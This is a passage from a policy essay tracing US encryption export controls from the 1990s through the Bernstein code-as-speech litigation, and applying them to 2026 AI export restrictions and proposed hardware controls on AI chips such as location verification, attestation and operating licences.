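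The administration did not follow this advice. Instead, on 1 October 1996, it announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery, the new name for escrow. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* notes that a company had to submit a plan for developing, making and marketing these products.

Clinton put the plan into effect in November by moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department. This should have helped exporters, because Commerce normally took foreign competition into account. But *Executive Order 13026* (Clinton, 1996; White House, 1996) specified that the Secretary of Commerce did not have to grant a licence or lift a control just because foreigners sold a comparable product. The order and an accompanying memorandum also directed that encryption return to the munitions list if a future export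 law did not allow adequate controls. The Justice Department gained a say in the process, and the State Department's encryption staff moved to Commerce.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, saw the bargain as a new version of Clipper. CDT's *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) objected that the plan would create a worldwide surveillance system without privacy safeguards. In September 1998, before the two-year offer ran out, the government made 56-bit products much easier to export without any promise of key recovery. It also began allowing exports of stronger products to banks, insurers, health-care companies and online merchants in dozens of countries.

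This came two months after the EFF broke DES in 56 hours. Customers now wanted 128 bits, and strong ciphers seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak ones. In December 1998 the government tried to preserve controls internationally by persuading the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market products only up to 64 bits. But each country could still decide how strictly to apply the agreement.

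On 16 September 1999 Vice-President Gore announced that the government would largely give up limits based on key length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. In June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on encryption among its members and ten close partners. In July the United States dropped licence requirements for the same countries so that American companies would not be at a disadvantage.

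### Why the government gave way

Opponents of the controls often argued that they were futile because foreigners could already buy strong encryption. Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this argument. The best evidence for it is *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University survey that counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss cipher IDEA.

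Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the survey. The researchers found products by searching the web and asking on mailing lists, including one run by the cypherpunks, and they counted products rather than sales. They judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be about the same, but reported no systematic tests. Only about a fifth of the foreign products used the stronger ciphers. The survey therefore shows that foreign buyers could get strong encryption in 1999, but not how many did.

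The availability of foreign encryption products cannot alone explain why the government relaxed the controls, because the government already knew about those products. Researchers had been counting them since 1993 and had shared the results with federal agencies and Congress. Clinton took foreign competition into account in his 1996 order and kept the controls anyway. By the time the government relaxed them, the controls were costing American companies more, and those companies had more influence.

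Nobody measured the total loss. Hoffman and colleagues proposed that later research combine their data with economic measures. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which they summarise, found that American software still dominated the world market. It also found that customers could not tell how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because it advertised DES, even if it was less secure than its maker claimed.

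The most detailed example of a lost market is Brokat, a German company that barely existed in 1994. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers, so Brokat sold it to them. A 1998 report by advisers to the Commerce Department credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, but because the U.S. government kept American companies from selling strong encryption abroad, it gave Brokat a way to sell its other products. The Irish company Baltimore Technologies also benefited from the restrictions, with a product that routed traffic from browsers with weak encryption through its own 128-bit program.

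The advisers came from industry, universities, non-profit groups and local police forces, so they were not all neutral about the controls. They also complained that escrow had damaged the reputation of products that did not contain it. Foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. This was false, but it was easy to believe because US officials had promoted key recovery for two years.

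European governments had another reason to be suspicious after an April 1999 report to the European Parliament described Echelon, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept satellite and other commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were stealing business secrets. Governments as different as Denmark, which had no encryption controls, and France, which had strict ones, now agreed that they needed to protect their communications from American spies. They therefore had little reason to join an escrow system that Washington had designed. European refusal had already hurt escrow in 1997, but the EU did not lift its own controls until five months after the new American rules. The EU's decision therefore explains the further American relaxation of July 2000 better than it explains those rules.

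By the late 1990s, the internet had made encryption a basic requirement for business software. Before the web, few companies needed to send secrets to strangers, but now banks and shops did so constantly. The growth of open-source software, which volunteers write and publish for anyone to use, also made the export rules harder to enforce, because programmers abroad could easily add encryption that an American company had left out.

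In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code online. Diffie and Landau say the government feared losing the same argument in the Supreme Court and used the new rules to have the case declared moot. This probably explains why the rules treated published source code so leniently, but not why companies could also sell finished 128-bit products, which were not at issue in the case.

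Pressure from Congress seems to best explain the timing of Gore's announcement. Since 1996, members had been proposing bills to loosen the controls, but they lacked the votes to override a veto. In 1999 one of these bills had passed all five House committees that had to consider it and was headed for a floor vote when the administration announced similar changes by regulation. By acting first, the administration kept the power to adjust the rules later. Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

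Positions inside the government had also shifted. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies would not put strong encryption in that software unless they could export it. The intelligence agencies had become less committed to the policy. Officials had defended it by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so their proposals came to suit police with a court order. The agencies wanted to collect foreign communications in bulk, and key recovery did little to help them do that.

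Foreign sales therefore look like the main reason the controls were relaxed, as Jarvis and Martin concluded about the wider dispute. But the companies also needed a reason to care about encryption, which online commerce gave them, and allies in Congress who could threaten to change the law.

### What the government kept

The export rules of January 2000 gave the US government most of what it needed to spy on other governments. After a technical review that was supposed to take only 30 days, retail products were nearly free of control. But products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail, so companies still needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. Diffie and Landau call this "a clever compromise", because national communications systems are the main target of American interception.

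Published source code needed no licence, but anyone who posted encryption code had to notify the government. Diffie and Landau thought that even this requirement might be an unconstitutional restraint on publication, and that it achieved little because intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. Exports to states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism remained banned. According to *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, giving controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, counted as exporting it to that person's home country.

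The U.S. Commerce Department continued to defend the remaining controls. It acknowledged that more countries could now make sophisticated products, but argued that most of those countries shared American interests and that a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. The looser policy also survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption a few weeks later, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea.

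### Export-grade ciphers after the export rules

The old limits kept weakening software long after companies were free to ignore them. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a list of the ciphers it can use, and the site chooses one. American sites in the 1990s had to work with export browsers, so their software included deliberately weak options. These typically used 512-bit public keys to agree on a session key. A public key has to be much longer than a DES key because an attacker solves a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, instead of trying every key. After 2000 there was no longer a good reason to offer these options to most customers, but programmers left them in widely used software.

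In March 2015, researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and other institutions announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled some point between the browser and the site, such as a public Wi-Fi network, could change the browser's request for a strong key into a request for an export-grade one. The site then sent back a 512-bit key, which the browser should have rejected, but a bug in software from Apple, Google and others made browsers accept it. The attacker could factor the key in several hours on about $100 of rented computing time. Many sites used the same weak key for long periods, so factoring it once let the attacker break new connections quickly.

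A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976, and it didn't depend on a browser bug. The site's signature on the exchange did not cover the choice of an export-grade option, so the browser could not tell that an attacker had altered its request. Most of the computation needed to break this kind of exchange depends only on a large prime number, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable sites used the same one. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. Roughly 8 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

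An attacker could force two computers to use weak export encryption even when both supported strong ciphers. The people at risk included Americans using up-to-date browsers to visit American sites, even though no law had ever limited the encryption they could use within the United States. The researchers demonstrated the attacks but did not report catching criminals using them. Software makers share the blame, since they could have deleted the export options years earlier. They fixed the problem by removing those options and making browsers refuse keys that were too short.

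## Code as speech: Bernstein v. United States and AI

Opponents of the export rules also argued in court that a program is a piece of writing, so the government could not demand a licence before someone published it. Decentralists now make the same argument about AI. Coin Center wrote in 2026 that the law had long protected the publication of code as speech, and then asked about code that does something. The 1990s cases support the claim about publication less firmly than its wording suggests, and a limit built into an AI chip raises the second, harder question.

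### Snuffle and the demand for a licence

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method he called Snuffle. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), he described it in a paper containing equations and in two programs written in the programming language C. He later wrote English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word.

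In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. It replied that Snuffle was a munition. In 1993 he filed separate requests for rulings on the paper and the code, but officials merged the requests and rejected them all, according to a summary that the law professor Michael Froomkin (1996) posted to a mailing list. In June 1995, four months after Bernstein sued, the government told him by letter that he could publish the paper and that it had never forbidden him to. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, found this disquieting. After the letter, the dispute was about the programs, and the government had to explain why it could require a licence for a method written in C but not for the same method written in equations.

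Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the suit and held that source code is speech. EFF (1996), which supported the suit, called this the first such ruling by a US court under the First Amendment, because earlier courts had treated software as speech only for copyright purposes. In December 1996 she held that the munitions licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication.

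By then the munitions rules no longer covered Snuffle, because President Clinton had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier. His order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might contain, apparently in reply to Patel's first ruling. Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, and Patel struck them down too in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997), partly because they treated encryption software more strictly than other software. She barred the government from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended that order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's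 *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a university's history of the case.

### The appeals court's reasoning

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal in December 1997 and ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

She began with a 1988 Supreme Court case about a city that required permits for newspaper racks. The Court held that officials cannot have unlimited discretion over who may speak, because people will censor themselves to stay on good terms with the licensing office, and nobody will know when the office abuses its power. Someone can challenge a licensing rule as a whole, not just its application to him, if the rule gives officials that kind of discretion and is closely enough connected to expression.

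The export rules clearly met the first condition. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave no more specific guidance.

The second condition was harder. Fletcher reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't run it until a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, or object code. Cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein could have explained Snuffle in English, but Fletcher did not think that justified requiring a licence. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations or graphs, but that would not allow the government to require prepublication review of economics papers that use them.

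The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without telling the user anything. Fletcher first answered that source code has to be compiled before it can control anything, which is a weak answer because compiling is easy. Her second answer was that if any practical function were enough to remove First Amendment protection, the government could license ordinary speech once computers could follow spoken commands. People now routinely give AI systems instructions in plain English, so this second answer is stronger today than it was in 1999.

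After finding that the rules were a prior restraint, Fletcher asked whether they had the safeguards the Supreme Court had required of film censors in 1965. Under those safeguards, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

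Her holding was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote, and she relied on a combination of facts: the rules covered scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The government could have removed the last two by writing clear criteria, setting deadlines and allowing appeals to a court. The opinion also did not protect finished products. The day after the ruling, Froomkin (1999) welcomed it as a major victory in *Statement on the Bernstein decision* but pointed out that its logic did not directly cover object code, the form in which most people get software.

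The other two judges were more doubtful. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher because programmers communicate through source code, but he agreed with the dissent that code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption source code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want it intend to use it to encrypt messages, not read it. He also noted that the rules let people publish printed articles containing code, which suggested that the government was trying to control a tool and not an idea. Fletcher gave this exemption less weight because the government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

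Nelson accepted that Bernstein used code to express scientific ideas and would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case. All three judges therefore agreed that source code is sometimes speech, but they disagreed about whether one academic's use of it justified striking down the rules for everyone.

### How the opinion lost its force

The government asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit issued an order withdrawing the May opinion and agreeing to have a larger panel hear the case again. Froomkin added a note to his statement warning that the opinion "is NOT law at this time".

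The larger panel never ruled, because the export rules of January 2000 replaced the licence requirement for published source code with a notice requirement. EFF's *Bernstein v. US Dept. of Justice* files show that in March Bernstein asked for the case to go back to Patel, though he opposed the government's attempt to cancel her order against the old rules. The appeals court sent it back in April.

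Bernstein renewed his challenge in 2002, arguing that the new rules still burdened researchers. At a hearing that October, Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino said the government did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional, because Bernstein had no concrete conflict with the government for a court to resolve. The Clearinghouse attributes the dismissal to lack of standing, while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, attributes it to lack of ripeness. Patel wrote that Bernstein could return if the government threatened to enforce the rules against him. In *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) promised to return if the government started harassing researchers.

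Bernstein had won the practical freedom to publish, but no binding precedent. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech. It may be, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and this one concerned rules that no longer exist. The Supreme Court precedents that Fletcher relied on still bind every court. Someone challenging an open-ended licensing scheme for publications could cite them without mentioning *Bernstein*.

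### Karn, Junger and Corley

The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography book but not a disk of its source code. He sued and lost in a Washington trial court in 1996, where the judge upheld the rules without deciding whether the code was speech. Treating the book and the disk differently seems absurd if the rules are about information, since both contained the same code, but makes some sense if they are about tools, because a buyer of the book still had to type or scan the code. Zimmermann's PGP book showed that this was not much of an obstacle.

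Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he needed a licence for four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but he would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled against him, reasoning that encryption software carries out encryption rather than merely explaining it, and is therefore indistinguishable from a machine built to encrypt.

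In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin's decision. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code even though code also performs a function, but said courts should consider that function when weighing the government's reasons for a rule. Under the test they pointed to, intermediate scrutiny, the government must show an important interest, a real harm and a rule that would directly reduce that harm. They added that national security can outweigh free speech. The record did not settle whether it did in this case, and the rules had changed since the argument, so the judges sent the case back to Gwin.

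In the third case, film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, under copyright law for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *Universal v Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred him from posting the program or even linking to other sites that had it. The judges accepted that code can be speech, but they treated the law as a limit on the program's function, unlocking films.

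Courts still cite the Sixth Circuit decision, sometimes together with Corley, for the principle that code is speech, even though the defendant in Corley lost. Together, the cases support a narrower principle. The First Amendment protects code that people use to communicate, and a regulation that suppressed code for the ideas it contains would very probably fail. A regulation aimed at what the code does has to pass an easier test, and some such regulations will pass it.

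### Five AI cases

A published training algorithm is the closest modern equivalent of Snuffle. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power and wants to post a paper and the source code. The government objects that the method would help China evade the chip controls. The paper is ordinary scientific speech, and the government conceded as much about Bernstein's. Other researchers would read the code to understand and test the method. Under every opinion in the 1990s cases except Gwin's, she would have at least a plausible claim, and an open-ended licence requirement would be very hard to defend. The government's best argument would be that national security outweighs her rights, but it would need evidence that this method was dangerous.

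*Bernstein* is harder to apply to open weights than to source code. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Nobody wrote them one by one, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads C. Fletcher's opinion depended on source code being meant for human readers, so weights are more like object code, which the opinion did not cover. The Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score also does little to support treating weights as speech, because musicians can read a score.

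A publisher of weights could reply that they resemble a digital music recording, which is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads. The First Amendment protects the recording because of what the listener hears, and a model's weights likewise produce text when someone runs them. But unlike a recording, which reproduces a performance that somebody chose to give, a model produces answers that its publisher has never seen. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, which is closer to Bernstein's use of code, but this is only one use among many.

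A court's ruling on a restriction would probably depend on the reason for it. If the government restricted a model because it could help people break into computers, a court could treat the rule as a limit on what the model does, not on speech, and ask for proof of the harm. If the government restricted a model because officials disliked its political answers, the publisher would have a much stronger case. Nobody can recall published weights, which helps the government because punishment after release comes too late to prevent the harm. But censors make the same argument about any secret, and courts do not accept it automatically.

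A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets users send questions over the internet. A licence requirement for foreign users would not stop anyone from publishing a program, so Bernstein's case is a poor fit. The company would have to argue that the model's answers are its own speech, or that users have a right to receive them. Both claims are more plausible for an essay about history than for a working program that the user never reads. In the 1990s, putting encryption software on the internet counted as an export because foreigners could then get the software. A foreigner who uses a hosted model gets its answers but not the model, so the government would also have to show that its export laws cover this kind of use.

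A physical chip has almost no claim to be speech. Fletcher distinguished scientific ideas from encryption products, and Gwin assumed that the government could control hardware when he compared software with it. In its newspaper-rack case, the Supreme Court noted that a city can require a building permit for a newspaper's printing plant because the permit rule applies to buildings in general. The newspaper could sue if officials misused the permit to punish it. A chip that trains language models is much like the printing plant. A company could object if the government denied it chips because of what its models say, but it could not use Bernstein to object to chip controls in general.

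Opponents of chip limits have a better argument against rules that force a chip maker to write new firmware, the basic software a device needs to work. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location verification, which could have this effect. The First Amendment normally stops the government from forcing people to express a message they reject. In 1977, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his licence plate. If code is speech, an order to write code might be compelled speech. Fletcher mentioned that encryption controls might raise this issue but did not decide it.

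Apple made this compelled-speech argument in 2016, after the FBI got a court order telling it to write software that would bypass the protections on a dead gunman's iPhone. According to National Law Review, the FBI bought a tool from someone else and dropped the case before a court could rule on the argument. The argument has done badly elsewhere. In *CDK Global v. Brnovich* (2021), a software company objected to an Arizona law that required it to let other firms connect to its systems for car dealers, which meant writing code. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the code would only carry out a function. The same is true of most firmware, and of the software car makers write to meet emissions limits, which few people would call a statement of the companies' beliefs.

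The claim would be stronger if the government made a chip maker deceive its customers. Chips usually check that an update carries the maker's digital signature, which shows the owner that the update is genuine. If officials ordered a company to sign a hidden tracking function and tell customers that none existed, they would be forcing it to lie. A public requirement would not force the company to deceive anyone, and the company could tell customers that the law made it add the feature and that it disagrees.

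### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Fable 5 was the public model, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system. The government cited national security risks, and the dispute concerned an alleged flaw in the models' safeguards against misuse. Anthropic shut both models down almost overnight. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA, a Singapore news broadcaster. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

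An export rule had therefore cut off American customers too. This may be because export law can count giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology as an export, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to exclude everyone.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the episode as cooperation, saying the department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic confirmed that the controls were gone and said it would start restoring access the next day. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

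Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to vetted partners. Such a request can have much the same effect as a licence requirement, but it is harder to challenge because there may be no formal decision to take to court. Coin Center argues on commercial grounds that foreign companies will avoid American models if the executive branch can cut off their access, and will choose open-weight models instead.

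If Anthropic had sued, a court would first have had to decide whether remote use of a model counts as an export, and then whether the restriction affected speech. If it did, the way the government restored access would have mattered a great deal. Officials allowed some customers back before others, and Lutnick used the word "approve". If officials made those choices without fixed criteria, the newspaper-rack precedent would have seriously weakened the government's case.

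The government would have had good arguments too. The Sixth Circuit asked for evidence of a real harm. If officials could prove a specific flaw in one system's safeguards, that would be better evidence than the general fear of foreign encryption the government offered in the 1990s. The restriction also lasted only 18 days, while the rules in Bernstein's case allowed 90 days before an application even reached the president.

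No court decided any of this, because the government lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to its terms. Something similar had happened to Bernstein, when the government twice rewrote the rules he was challenging. But Bernstein was an academic who could wait more than four years for an appeals court to rule. A company with its main products offline loses customers every day, so it has a strong reason to accept conditions that it might have defeated in court.

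## Hardware limits on AI chips: what is proposed and what exists

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models with a single order to Anthropic, which controlled the service they relied on. A chip already installed in a foreign data centre is harder to control because it runs without help from its maker or the US government. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would give outsiders some control over the chip after its sale. Some would only make it report information, while others would let someone stop it from running.

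Two surveys cover the engineering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not tests on chips, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

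### Location verification by timed signals

Satellite positioning would be the obvious way to find a chip, but the signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and are fairly easy to fake. Most proposals therefore time a message over the internet:

1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back. A signature is a number that only the holder of the private key can calculate but that anyone with the matching public key can check.
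3. The server checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. Other servers do the same, and each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server.

The limit comes from the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the figure to about 100 kilometres.

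| Time for the reply | Farthest the chip can be, at light speed | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |

If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and a server in Singapore gets its signed reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be in mainland China. The mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, too far for a signal to travel there and back in that time. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Malaysia or in much of China. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has been moved, because congestion and indirect routes also cause delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume a chip is in a forbidden country when its replies are too slow to rule that out. Honest owners with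 poor connections would then have to prove where their chips are in some other way.

Regulators can narrow the possible location by assuming that messages travel at typical internet speeds, but the result is less certain because a chip with an unusually direct connection would seem closer than it is. The strict light-speed limit doesn't have this weakness. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published *Tracking AI Chips* in September 2026, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. An accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it may not be enough for a data centre near a border.

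The only secret in location verification is the chip's private key, which must stay inside the chip because another device with a copy could answer in its place. The regulator needs only the public key, so, unlike Clipper, the method doesn't require escrow agents to store secret keys. The owner reveals that a particular chip is connected and roughly where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method does not expose the data the chip is processing.

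Ansari rates the software version as near-term and says a hardware version with strong protection against tampering would require R&D. Researchers have already demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. IAPS's early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warning that the limitations have received too little attention. It recommends using signals to generate leads and sending inspectors to follow up. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open how the method would work for millions of chips, or for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security.

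### Attestation

A timed reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip running the right software, which attestation is meant to check. Ansari describes how this works on Nvidia's H100. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then measure the loaded firmware, sign the result and send it to a verifier, who compares it with what a genuine, unaltered chip should report.

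The chip keeps its private key, and the verifier again needs only the public one. Someone who stole a list of public keys could recognise the chips but could not read anything on them. The key the manufacturer uses to sign firmware is a more powerful secret, because whoever controls it can change what the chip does, possibly including what it reports about itself.

In its simplest form, attestation reveals the chip's identity and the firmware it runs. Researchers also hope to let a developer prove that it ran a safety test or stayed under a training limit, without showing anyone the model or the data. Ansari cites an assessment that such detailed checks are not yet possible unless the verifier can see the customer's code or data.

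Cloud companies already sell attestation to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. When a government uses it to check a machine's owner, the possible attacker is the owner, who has physical possession of the chip. Defending against such an attacker is hard. Researchers repeatedly broke the defences of Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors. Ansari therefore rates attestation near-term where it builds on existing products, but says that a version able to resist a hostile government requires R&D. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and the survey also notes that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover jobs running on several chips at once.

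### Metering of computation

Metering would let a chip keep a trustworthy record of how much work it has done. A counter would track something that rises with use, such as clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor), energy or data moved to memory. The chip would sign the total with its private key, and a regulator would check the signature.

Governments might want this because some laws already depend on the amount of computation. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, but 10,000 of them would need less than 12 days. A regulator would therefore have to add up the meter readings from every chip in a training run, and to do that it must know which chips worked together. An owner could understate the total by reporting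 only some of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt their links to one another, so that whoever issues the keys also knows how large the cluster is.

The owner reveals how hard the chips worked and when. A regulator might also try to determine whether the chips were training a model or doing something else, such as simulating the weather. In one test that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody had systematically tested the software against owners trying to disguise their work.

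The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and firmware can access them. They might be adequate for a cooperative cloud company but would be the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari rates metering that could withstand cheating as requiring R&D, and cites another study that found no working prototype.

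### Operating licences and the kill switch

An operating licence adds a consequence to the meter:

1. A licence provider, which could be a regulator or the manufacturer, writes a small file that names one chip and an amount of work. It signs the file with its private key.
2. The chip checks the signature with the provider's public key, which the factory has stored in memory that nobody can alter. It also checks that the file names this chip and that nobody has used it before.
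3. The chip works, and its meter counts down.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new licence.

The chip only has to read a file, so it does not need a constant connection to the provider, which is why researchers call the scheme offline licensing. It could suit a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet, where timed signals wouldn't work. The owner has to reveal which chips need new licences and how much they are being used. The provider could also ask for more before signing, such as evidence of a safety test.

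The most important secret in this scheme is the licence provider's private key. It can't decrypt anything the chip processes, so it is less intrusive than an escrowed Clipper key. But the licence provider can stop a chip by not renewing its licence, whereas Clipper's escrow agents could not switch off a telephone.

An ordinary remote kill switch leaves a chip running until someone sends an order to stop, which the owner might block. A chip that needs a licence stops unless someone sends permission to continue. This makes the control harder to evade but riskier for an honest owner, whose chips would stop if the provider went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or fell out with the owner's government. Some designers would reduce the risk by requiring several governments to agree.

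Intel already sells processors with some features locked until the customer buys a licence. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a research institute, under which an unlicensed AI chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A more drastic design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, so space on the chip is not the obstacle.

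Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If work had started when the survey came out in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Companies would keep selling chips without the mechanisms in the meantime, so O'Gara and colleagues favour measures that can reach existing chips through software. Ansari rates remote disabling as still requiring technical R&D, and as politically speculative because many governments would refuse to depend on someone else's permission.

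Whether any of these mechanisms is ready also depends on who might cheat. Fairly modest protection may deter a data-centre company that would lose its business if caught tampering. A government that doesn't mind being discovered and can spend heavily on opening up chips would require protection that nobody has yet demonstrated on an AI chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act requires much less than an operating licence. Its most detailed recent text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers advanced AI chips that already need an export licence, and computers that contain them, if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. It exempts ordinary processors, network switches and any chips inside the United States.

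The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad or change hands there. The text lists four kinds:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular statements from an American company, or another one that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
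- other methods that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill calls the second kind "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not by a chip. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip, if Commerce allowed it. Commerce could also set different rules by region and company, so a trusted cloud provider might submit paperwork while a new buyer in a smuggling hub had to answer signals.

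| Time after the Act becomes law | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Commerce publishes draft rules |
| 1 year | Final rules, and a mechanism for every covered export |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Commerce studies stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after each study | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

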